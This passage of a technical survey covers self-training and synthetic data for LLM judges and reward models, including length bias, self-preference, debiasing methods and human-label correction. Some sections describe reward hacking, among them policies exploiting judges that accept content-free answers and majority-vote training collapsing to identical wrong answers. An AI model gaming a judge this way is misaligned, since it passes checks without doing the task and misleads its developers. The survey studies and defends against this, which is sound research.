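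The student's rule has a lower loss than a rule that is right on every pair, because it matches 860 of the 1,000 labels and the correct rule would match only 780.

The example rests on four assumptions:

- The student can tell the two groups apart.
- One simple rule gives the right answer throughout each group.
- The evaluator's errors within a group are scattered, with no pattern of their own.
- The student fits the majority and does not memorise individual labels.

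Real data will violate all of them to some degree. A student that memorised every label would stay at 78%, but one too simple to treat the groups differently might learn the correct rule from the ordinary pairs, apply it everywhere, and get all 1,000 right.

### When errors average out

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a student can be more accurate than the classifier that labelled its data. The student's training objective penalises it for departing from those labels and for changing its prediction when an input changes slightly. For an evaluator, a slight change might be rewording one sentence of a response.

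The central condition is called expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if small changes can turn them into the same thing. Expansion requires any small set of inputs that share a correct label to be at least c times as common when its neighbours are included. The mislabelled inputs can form such a set, so they have many correctly labelled neighbours. The penalty forces the student to treat neighbours alike, so the correct labels replace the wrong ones.

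The theorem requires an expansion factor above 3 and fewer than a third of the labels wrong in every class. It then guarantees

```
student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × labeller's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ
```

Here μ is the share of inputs so close to another class that a small change could alter the correct label. The value of c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. With 10% of labels wrong in each class and an expansion factor of 6, c is 6 and the student's error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. When c falls to 3, the first term equals the labeller's own error, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

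The worked example meets the requirement on label errors, with 22% wrong, but fails the one on expansion. Rewording a sentence doesn't change which answer is longer, so every neighbour of a pair whose longer answer is worse is another such pair. The 200 pairs therefore have an expansion factor of 1, with no correctly labelled ordinary pairs nearby to correct the errors. Cutting the padding from a long answer without changing its content would connect these pairs to the ordinary ones.

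The training loop in He et al. has no penalty for inconsistent predictions, so the theorem would not apply to it even on favourable data. The dialogue metric MDD-Eval did use such a penalty.

### When errors come back as labels

In self-training, confirmation bias occurs when a model reinforces its own errors by learning from them as labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured this in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with human labels for either 500 or 4,000 images. The classifier labelled the rest and updated those labels after every pass through the data. During training, it became much more certain of its wrong predictions.

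Two training changes reduced the problem. One puts at least 16 human-labelled images in each batch of 100, because a random batch contains only about one when there are 500 labels. The other, called mixup, trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes the classifier less certain in general. The table shows error rates on validation images.

| Self-training method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
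|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Arazo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the human labels alone, which had test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain self-training therefore seems to have helped a classifier that was already reasonably accurate and harmed one that started out poor. The comparison is loose because the classifiers without self-training had some extra safeguards against overfitting.

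In the worked example, overturning the student's bad rule takes 81 correct human labels on pairs where the long answer is worse, since 60 + 81 is more than 140. If the human labels have the same mix of pairs as the rest of the data, that means labelling about 405 pairs. Counting each human label five times reduces this to 17 labels on such pairs, or about 85 in all. But more weight can also make results worse. With mixup and 500 labels, raising the minimum from 16 to 64 human-labelled images per batch increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

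### Reward models that gained

He et al. ran their loop for three rounds on three evaluators. They hid most of the labels in existing preference datasets, so they could compare two of the evaluators with versions trained on all the labels. The third, PairRM, was already a preference model, and they gave it no labels.

| Evaluator | Labelled pairs | RewardBench before | After | With all labels | Chat Hard before | Chat Hard after |
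|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, 0.4B | None | 58.0 | 70.1 | Not tested | 53.3 | 43.0 |
| Gemma, 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |

The Llama evaluator came within two points of full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels, which is strong evidence that self-training can work for reward models. Gemma's confidence also rose over the three rounds, but its predicted probabilities moved closer to its actual accuracy. Confirmation bias would have moved them further away overall.

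PairRM looks more like the worked example. Its average score rose by 12 points, but its Chat Hard score fell by 10, to below chance. He et al. attribute the falls on Chat Hard to answer length. The ordinary Chat section tends to reward longer answers and Chat Hard shorter ones, and a small model has difficulty scoring well on both.

A low starting score on one kind of pair does not mean self-training will make an evaluator worse at judging such pairs. PairRM started at 39.8 on Safety, so it was wrong on most of those pairs, yet it finished at 88.9. That gain accounts for the whole rise in its average score. Llama also started below 50 on Chat Hard and improved. The test sections do not match groups in the training data, and an evaluator's confident labels can be right even where its labels are generally poor. He and colleagues warn that a weak starting model could spread its errors through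 the training data, though they expect the confidence threshold to limit this.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model write 64 responses to a prompt, and forms a new training pair from only the two that the evaluator rates best and worst. The next table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the evaluator's pick from 64 summaries beat a single summary by the same writer, as judged by a separate evaluator trained on human choices.

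| Training data | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, self-labelled | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs slightly hurt the reward model, while choosing extremes improved it by more than the roughly one percentage point that doubling the human data usually brings. But the evaluator that picked the extremes compared summaries directly, which tends to be more accurate, and it already agreed with human labels 72.5% of the time. The new reward model matched that level of agreement but did not exceed it.

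Pace and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's probabilities are never off by more than ε on any pair, then with enough responses the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 90% when ε is 0.05. This guarantee is limited because ε must cover the evaluator's largest error on any pair. If the evaluator gives a long answer a 70% chance of being preferred when people would always reject it, ε is at least 0.7, which makes 1 − 2ε negative and the guarantee meaningless.

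Pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses removes random errors much better than it removes a consistent preference, such as one for length. Suppose quality and length vary independently among the responses, both follow a bell curve, and they contribute equally to the score. Of two random responses, the one with the higher score is better 75% of the time and longer 75% of the time. For the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 responses, both figures exceed 99%. Nearly every label is then correct, but length predicts the labels as well as quality does, so training on these pairs doesn't teach the student to stop rewarding length.

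Pace and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using each new reward model to label data for the next. The gain in agreement with human labels shrank, while the quality of the best-of-64 picks kept rising. They attribute the difference to the human test data, which contains responses unlike those the language model now generates. That is plausible, but the evaluators that measured the rise in quality were also learned, and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

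### Models that score their own answers

In the next two systems, one language model both writes the answers and judges them. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) started with Llama 2 70B and a small set of human-ranked answers. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, scored each one three times on a scale of 0 to 5, and was trained with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The next round used the newly trained model to both write and judge.

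| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers it scored 5 that people ranked top | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Round 1 is the model before it trained on any of its own scores. The judge improved even though no new examples of judging entered the training data. The paper suggests this happened because the model became better at following instructions in general. The judge's perfect scores did not become more reliable in the last round. Answers more than doubled in length, and the paper acknowledges that this may have contributed to the win rate, since GPT-4 decided the winners. In a blind test with 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also increasingly preferred the later models' answers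 to a baseline model's.

A judge can agree more with human rankings even as its bias toward longer answers does more damage, because the test of agreement uses a fixed set of human-written answers while the training loop keeps producing longer ones. A small bias may rarely change how the judge ranks two answers in the test set, yet still determine which of four similar new answers the model learns to imitate.

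*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth in answer length to the judge's bias and adds a rule to limit length. The pipeline treats answers near the top score as equally good and chooses the shortest, and likewise rejects the longest of those near the bottom score.

```
top group starts at:    (1 − ρ) × highest score + ρ × lowest score
bottom group ends at:   (1 − ρ) × lowest score + ρ × highest score
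```

If scores range from 2.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.2, the top group starts at 4.4, so a short answer scoring 4.5 would be chosen over a long one scoring 4.8. Over four rounds with Llama 3 8B, the average answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters.

The system also trains the model as a judge. The model acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of its own judgements, and learns to prefer the ones it picks. On a version of the GPT-4 comparison that corrects for length, the win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. It reached 35.5% with the length rule but no meta-judge, so training the judge added about four points and the rest of the loop produced most of the gain. The meta-judge also favoured longer judgements, so the researchers had to filter those too.

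### When agreement is the reward

These loops ran for only three or four rounds, too few to show their long-term effects. The risk is clearer in training with majority votes, where each attempt earns a reward if it matches the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that performance improved at first with this method but later collapsed.

The reward makes this possible because it measures only how often the attempts agree. If five of eight attempts at the train prompt end in 16:15, the average reward is 5/8. The model can raise that average by getting the sum right more often, which presumably happens early on, or by giving the same wrong answer every time. A model that answered "12:00" to every question would get the maximum reward. Once all attempts agree, their rewards are equal, and a model trained with a method like J1's learns nothing more from them.

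*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which seeks guarantees for such loops, studies a simple case in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. If training fits this target exactly, with the scaling constant set to 1, each round squares the odds between two answers. An answer that starts at 60% against another's 40% rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

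A fixed preference can have a similar effect over many rounds. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generator that repeatedly retrains on the outputs that a reward function selects. With a large pool of candidates, each round multiplies the odds of one output over another by the exponential of the difference in their rewards. If half of the outputs are long at the start and the reward gives long outputs an extra 0.5 points, they make up 82% of outputs after three rounds and over 99% after ten.

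Alternating between two rewards can prevent this collapse. Suppose each reward applies half the time and favours a different kind of output, boosting the other kind at most a fifth as much. Each kind's share of the outputs then settles between 37.5% and 62.5%. But this result concerns diversity, not correctness, and it requires two rewards that favour different outputs. The model also keeps both rewards fixed, while an evaluator in self-training changes every round.

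### Do judges favour their own outputs?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote. It is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

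Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they counted how often it chose a particular answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
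| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three showed no clear bias. Stronger models were not reliably less biased. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge compared five qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, before giving its verdict.

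Llama-3.2-3B's small difference is not evidence of fairness, because the model almost never chose the same answer when the order was swapped and so had hardly any stable preferences to measure. The large differences depend on the two scoring models that divided the pairs into equal and unequal. Human experts agreed with that division in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If the scoring models consistently undervalued LongCat's answers, LongCat would look biased even if it judged its own answers correctly.

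*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose 20 story elements at a time from the same list of 200. Each model made 30 selections. The models then rated these selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. The advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same rating.

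All ten judges rated selections higher when told that the selections were their own than when told that another language model had made them, regardless of who had actually made them. The difference was 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on which quality they were rating. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who made a selection.

The blind result does not rule out self-preference in judges of written answers. Chae and colleagues note earlier work that attributes self-preference to familiarity, with judges favouring text they find predictable. A list of ready-made story elements leaves little opportunity for this effect. However, they also cite a study that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

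How a judge's bias toward its own answers affects self-training depends on which models write the candidates. If a model judges only its own answers, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A preference for familiar text still affects the ranking, because some of the answers are more typical of the model than others, and training then rewards the most typical ones. When the candidates come from several models, even an equal bonus for all of the judge's own answers affects which answer is chosen.

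### Agreement between related models

A loop can also involve several models, as when one model writes training data, a student model learns from it, and the first model or a related one judges the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes the resulting bias, in which a judge favours students trained on data from itself or a related model. A check for self-preference alone would miss this bias because no model in the loop judges its own output. Similarly, Malik and colleagues' reward models slightly favoured the language models they came from.

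Agreement between two judges, which developers often treat as a sign that a label is right, is weaker evidence when the judges make the same mistakes. We can add a second evaluator with the same weakness to the example of 1,000 pairs, so that both are right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and 30% of the pairs where the longer answer is worse. We assume that their errors are independent within each group, which is optimistic for related models.

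| Pairs | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (800) | 648 | 8 | 98.8% |
| Longer answer is worse (200) | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| All (1,000) | 666 | 106 | 86.3% |

If the errors were independent across all 1,000 pairs, two evaluators with 78% accuracy would be right 92.6% of the time when they agreed. The shared weakness lowers this to 86.3%. Of the 106 wrong labels that pass the check, 98 come from the pairs with a worse long answer. On those pairs, labels that both evaluators agree on are right only 15.5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single evaluator's labels. Training a student on the agreed labels would therefore give it an even larger majority for the long answer on those pairs, 98 to 18 instead of 140 to 60.

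Related models are likely to share such weaknesses because much of their training data is the same, and sometimes one was trained on the other's outputs. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while results by independent criteria stagnate or decline. To detect this, a developer needs labels whose errors have a different source, such as results from running a program or human judgements.

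## Synthetic examples that target a known shortcut

A developer who knows that an evaluator favours long answers can add training pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so that the evaluator gets them wrong if it relies on length.

Suppose the data for the train prompt contains only the first pair below, in which the right answer is also the longer one. The developer then adds the other three pairs.

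| Pair | First response | Second response | Label | Loss if the evaluator uses length | Loss if it uses arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Thanks for asking. The time at which you will arrive is 16:15." | "At 16:05." | First is better | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Added | "At 16:15." | "Thanks for asking. The time at which you will arrive is 16:05." | First is better | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Added | "At 16:15." | "Thanks for asking. The time at which you will arrive is 16:15." | Tie | 1.13 | 0.69 |
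| Added | "At 16:05." | "Thanks for asking. The time at which you will arrive is 16:05." | Tie | 1.13 | 0.69 |

The last two columns compare an evaluator that gives two points for the longer response with one that gives two points for the right time. The first two pairs use the usual pairwise loss. A tie counts as half a win for each side:

```
tie loss = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],   where d is the score difference
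```

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. On the original pair, both evaluators have the same loss, so training on it does not favour arithmetic. Over all four pairs, the average loss is 1.13 for the evaluator that uses length and 0.41 for the one that uses arithmetic.

The proportions matter because too many examples of the second pair could teach the evaluator the opposite shortcut. If the second pair were three times as common as the first and there were no ties, an evaluator that used only length would do best by deducting ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points for it.

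### Responses borrowed from other prompts

The cheapest way to get such pairs is to rearrange existing data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, which stands for "robust reward model", did this with 700,000 preference pairs:

1. Give each prompt its own two responses and four more, taken from two other prompts at random.
2. Pair up the six responses in every possible way.
3. Keep the original label if both responses belong to the prompt. If only one belongs, mark it as chosen. If neither does, label the pair a tie.

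Each original pair yields 14 new ones. Eight compare a response that belongs to the prompt with one that doesn't, and six are ties. A long answer about trains now wins under the train prompt and loses under a prompt about soup, so length predicts the label less well. Bold type and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt also become less predictive, and the developer doesn't need to list these features.

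Because most of the new pairs are easy, Liu and colleagues took a random half of them and kept only the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs. The table shows RewardBench results for a 9-billion-parameter model that compares two responses directly.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
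|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With borrowed responses | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

Scores rose on Chat Hard but fell by four points on Reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code are less affected by such artefacts in the first place.

In the original data, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. When the original reward model picked the best of 64 answers, its picks averaged 2,992 characters, compared with 1,770 for the robust model. After a correction for length, a language model trained on the original model's choices won 33.5% of comparisons with GPT-4, and one trained on the robust model's choices won 52.5%. ODIN, an earlier reward model that separates length from quality, led to a win rate of 48.3%, so addressing length alone gave most of the gain.

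Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the chosen responses. The robust model was less likely than the ordinary one to pick responses with that phrase.

They argue that their added pairs remove the influence of such features altogether, but an evaluator could still favor length. It could choose the on-topic response when there is only one, and the longer response when both are on topic. This rule fits every added label, because both responses are on topic only in the original data. The evaluator's shorter picks suggest that it didn't learn this rule, though the data allows it.

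### Pairs that differ in one quality

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) classifies RRM as a method that weakens the influence of irrelevant features, and Crome as one that strengthens the influence of relevant ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues introduced Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). In Crome, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair.

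The rewrite usually changes other things too. For example, making an explanation clearer tends to make it longer. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns not to favor the extra length by itself. Like RRM, Crome keeps only the pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model in its training set.

Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, again with RewardBench.

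| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

RRM raised the Reasoning score here, so the method does not always cause the loss that Liu and colleagues saw. The two groups used different training data.

Crome's lead over RRM came mostly from Safety, and Crome did worse than RRM on Chat Hard. Some of the lead may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer unsafe, which it needed to rewrite the answers. In a version of the evaluator that compares two responses directly, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini wrote the new answers and by 2.6 points when the smaller Gemma 3 27B wrote them. reWordBench provides better evidence that Crome removes shortcuts. It alters RewardBench examples without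 changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With Gemini's rewrites, the version of Crome that compares responses directly beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, none of which it had trained on.

Ties under unrelated questions leave the same loophole as RRM. Srivastava and colleagues tested a variant that could close it, in which the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. The two answers then form a tie under the original question. This variant did best on reWordBench, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. However, the rewritten content never matches perfectly. Srivastava and colleagues warn that even a plain paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would make the tie label false.

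### Choosing which ties to add

RRM and Crome both add many pairs, which slows training. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ask which ties, or pairs of equally good responses, are worth keeping. They create a tie by matching the chosen response from a real pair with a copy that differs only in features known to be irrelevant, for example one with the emojis deleted.

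The pull of a tie on the score difference d is σ(d) − ½. This is 0.025 if the model scores the two versions 0.1 points apart, compared with 0.38 if it scores them 2 points apart. Moya and colleagues therefore keep the ties with the largest score differences, which only requires scoring each response. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule based on these differences alone has a larger expected effect.

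They tested the rule mainly on language models trained with DPO, so most of the evidence about evaluators is indirect. In one task, a 1-billion-parameter model recommended one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and random noise determined which was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, pointed to the better hotel in training and to the worse one in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The model was right 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. Selected ties also beat random ties by about 7.5 points in a small reward model trained on artificial data.

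The researchers chose which features were irrelevant in these tasks. They did not establish how to make reliable ties from ordinary text, where deleting a list or a technical term may also remove something useful.

### Bad responses with attractive features

A more direct approach is to give the rejected response the feature that the evaluator overvalues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much reward models overvalue five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. In an example for length, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise became a 41-word sentence that added little information. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair carried similar traces of its style.

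Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of these judges in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half the cases for jargon and vagueness. Having more of a feature correlated with the models' choices at +0.36 and with people's at −0.12, averaged across the five features. Part of the cause was in the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

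To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

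Disagreement fell on average, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Every new pair had the feature in the rejected response, so training could only lower these preferences further. Measuring the bias first would have shown that neither feature needed correcting.

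GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses in these training pairs, so a reward model could also learn to penalise GPT-4o's style, which would be a new shortcut. That shortcut can't easily explain the improvement, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair, but it could make the reward model less accurate elsewhere.

### Twelve biases at once

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, extended the approach to 12 biases, including a preference for citations, for a confident tone and for whichever response comes first. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench, takes human-labelled pairs and alters them so that a bias favours the worse response. On the main measure, the share of correct verdicts that the bias overturns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.2%.

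GPT-4o wrote extra rejected responses for training that contained a subtle error and an attractive feature, such as a citation. For biases in the presentation, the researchers instead changed the order or the surrounding text. They used reinforcement learning to train a judge. They also trained a reward model, using a loss that compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

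| Evaluator | Targeted examples | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with bias added | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | No | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Judge | Yes | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Reward model | No | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% |
| Reward model | Yes | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

The evaluators became much harder to mislead, but the fourth column suggests that they overcorrected. An evaluator that ignored citations would do equally well with and without them. These evaluators did better when the bias was present, possibly because they had learned to treat an attractive feature as a sign of a bad response. An honest answer with a useful citation might then lose points. The rewriting may also have made some test pairs easier, so the figures don't prove that the evaluators overcorrected.

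Scores also fell on JudgeBench, from 53.4 to 49.7 for the judge and from 62.3 to 58.3 for the reward model, although the reward model gained about three points on RewardBench. For these results, the judge was trained on one targeted pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of overturned verdicts was no lower, at 11.9%, and the judge's RewardBench score dropped from 79.7 to 75.2.

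GPT-4o also checked whether the chosen response was still the better one, which removed 11.9% of the generated examples. In one removed example, the request to add attractive formatting had turned a poor reply into a useful guide that was better than the chosen response. Since a model may judge its own text poorly, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, a model from another developer. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the examples.

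Much of that agreement could be due to chance. GPT-4o had accepted 88.1% of the examples, and if Qwen had accepted the same share at random, the two would still have agreed 79% of the time. A human check provides stronger evidence. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the accepted examples and found that the chosen response was still better in 96, though the intended feature was present in only 87. Neither check tests whether GPT-4o's rejected responses have a recognisable style.

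### Answers with no content

Some judges compare an answer with a stored correct one and decide whether they match. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many such judges accepted answers with no content. To fix this, the researchers created synthetic negatives. They drew 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 labelled examples, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. They labelled these sentences incorrect because a first sentence usually announces a solution without giving any of it. They made sure that none of the empty answers used in the test appeared among these sentences.

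The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted ten kinds of empty answer across five sets of questions. The last column gives the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
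| The same plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training had already removed most of the problem, even though Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled the 160,000 examples, itself accepted 66.8% of the empty answers. The student probably didn't learn this flaw because few of its training answers were empty. The extra negatives helped most in the worst case, which is important when the judge supplies rewards, because a language model in training can exploit even one kind of empty answer that the judge accepts. They did negligible harm to ordinary accuracy. There was little risk of overcorrection because an empty answer, unlike a list or a citation, is never a good one.

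### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem only after it had ruined a training run. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the judge kept rewarding them. The team's synthetic negatives cover how solutions begin. They note that phrases near the end, such as those announcing a check of the result, might also fool a judge, but they don't study this.

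General-purpose bad examples help less than examples that target a known shortcut. Zhou and colleagues trained the same reward model on OffsetBias, an earlier dataset of superficially appealing wrong answers that doesn't target each bias separately. The share of overturned verdicts fell from 33.3% to 29.6%. With their own targeted examples and the same loss, it fell to 14.4%. The comparison favours the targeted examples because the test covers the same 12 biases, but it also shows that examples help most with the biases they were written for.

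Developers who change the training loss instead of the data also have to identify each shortcut in advance. The penalty that Ye and colleagues add to the pairwise loss needs a separate measure for each shortcut, such as a word count for length or a language model's rating for tone. Tests for artefacts can suggest what to measure, but a developer has to recognise a feature before building examples around it.

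RRM and Crome come closest to an exception, because neither needs a list of shortcuts. RRM works on features that don't depend on the prompt, so it offers less protection against a shortcut that misleads only in certain contexts, such as technical language in answers to medical questions. Crome needs a list of good qualities, which a language model writes. If the list omits a quality, the reward model gets no examples that isolate it.

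## Checking and correcting an evaluator with a few human labels

Held-out synthetic pairs have the same artefacts as the training pairs and are missing the same kinds of real mistake, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified. Measuring how well an evaluator performs in use therefore requires human labels on ordinary outputs. A few hundred labels are enough for a rough check, and they can also help correct the evaluator's results.

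### What to label

Suppose an evaluator will mark answers to travel questions as right or wrong. To check it reliably, the developer first draws a random sample of answers from the models the evaluator will judge, using questions that were not in its training data. People label these answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. At least two people label some of the same answers, so the developer can measure how often they agree. The developer doesn't use these labels to train the evaluator or to decide when to stop training.

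Overall accuracy can hide an evaluator's failure to catch one type of error. If 10 of 200 answers give the time in the wrong time zone and the evaluator accepts 8 of them, its overall accuracy drops by only four points. Counting results by type of error reveals the failure, but with only ten examples, the true share of time-zone mistakes that the evaluator accepts could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A developer who worries about one type of mistake has to look for more examples of it and report them separately, because a sample with extra mistakes of that type no longer represents ordinary answers.

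The sample should also include outputs from models newer than the evaluator's training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on pairs of right and wrong solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The solutions came from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt. The judges were then tested on solutions from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on these, and accuracy fell in all nine combinations of base model and training method. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them, so outdated training data explains at least part of the drop. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

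### Subtracting the evaluator's average error

Averaging an evaluator's verdicts over thousands of outputs leaves its bias in place. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small human-labelled sample to estimate the bias and subtract it. Let f be 1 if the evaluator passes an output and 0 if it fails it, and let y be the human verdict on the same scale. With N unlabelled outputs and n labelled ones:

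```
corrected rate = mean of f (unlabelled) − mean of (f − y) (labelled)
variance       = Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N
95% margin     = 1.96 × √variance
```

For example, an evaluator passes 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People label another 200, with these results:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 110 | 34 | 144 |
| Evaluator fails | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

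The evaluator passes 72% of the labelled answers and people pass 60%, so its average error is 12 points.

```
mean error     = (34 − 10)/200 = 0.12
corrected rate = 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58
Var(f − y)     = 44/200 − 0.12² = 0.2056
95% margin     = 1.96 × √(0.2056/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.063
```

The corrected pass rate is 58%, plus or minus 6.3 points. The evaluator's own figure of 70% looks much more precise because its sampling margin is only 0.9 points, but it lies outside the corrected range.

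The correction does not require the evaluator to be accurate, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same source. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions for some cases where the sources differ. The evaluator must also be independent of the labelled sample. If it had trained on those 200 answers, it might match nearly all of the human verdicts on them, and the correction would then be close to zero even if the evaluator were biased on the unlabelled outputs.

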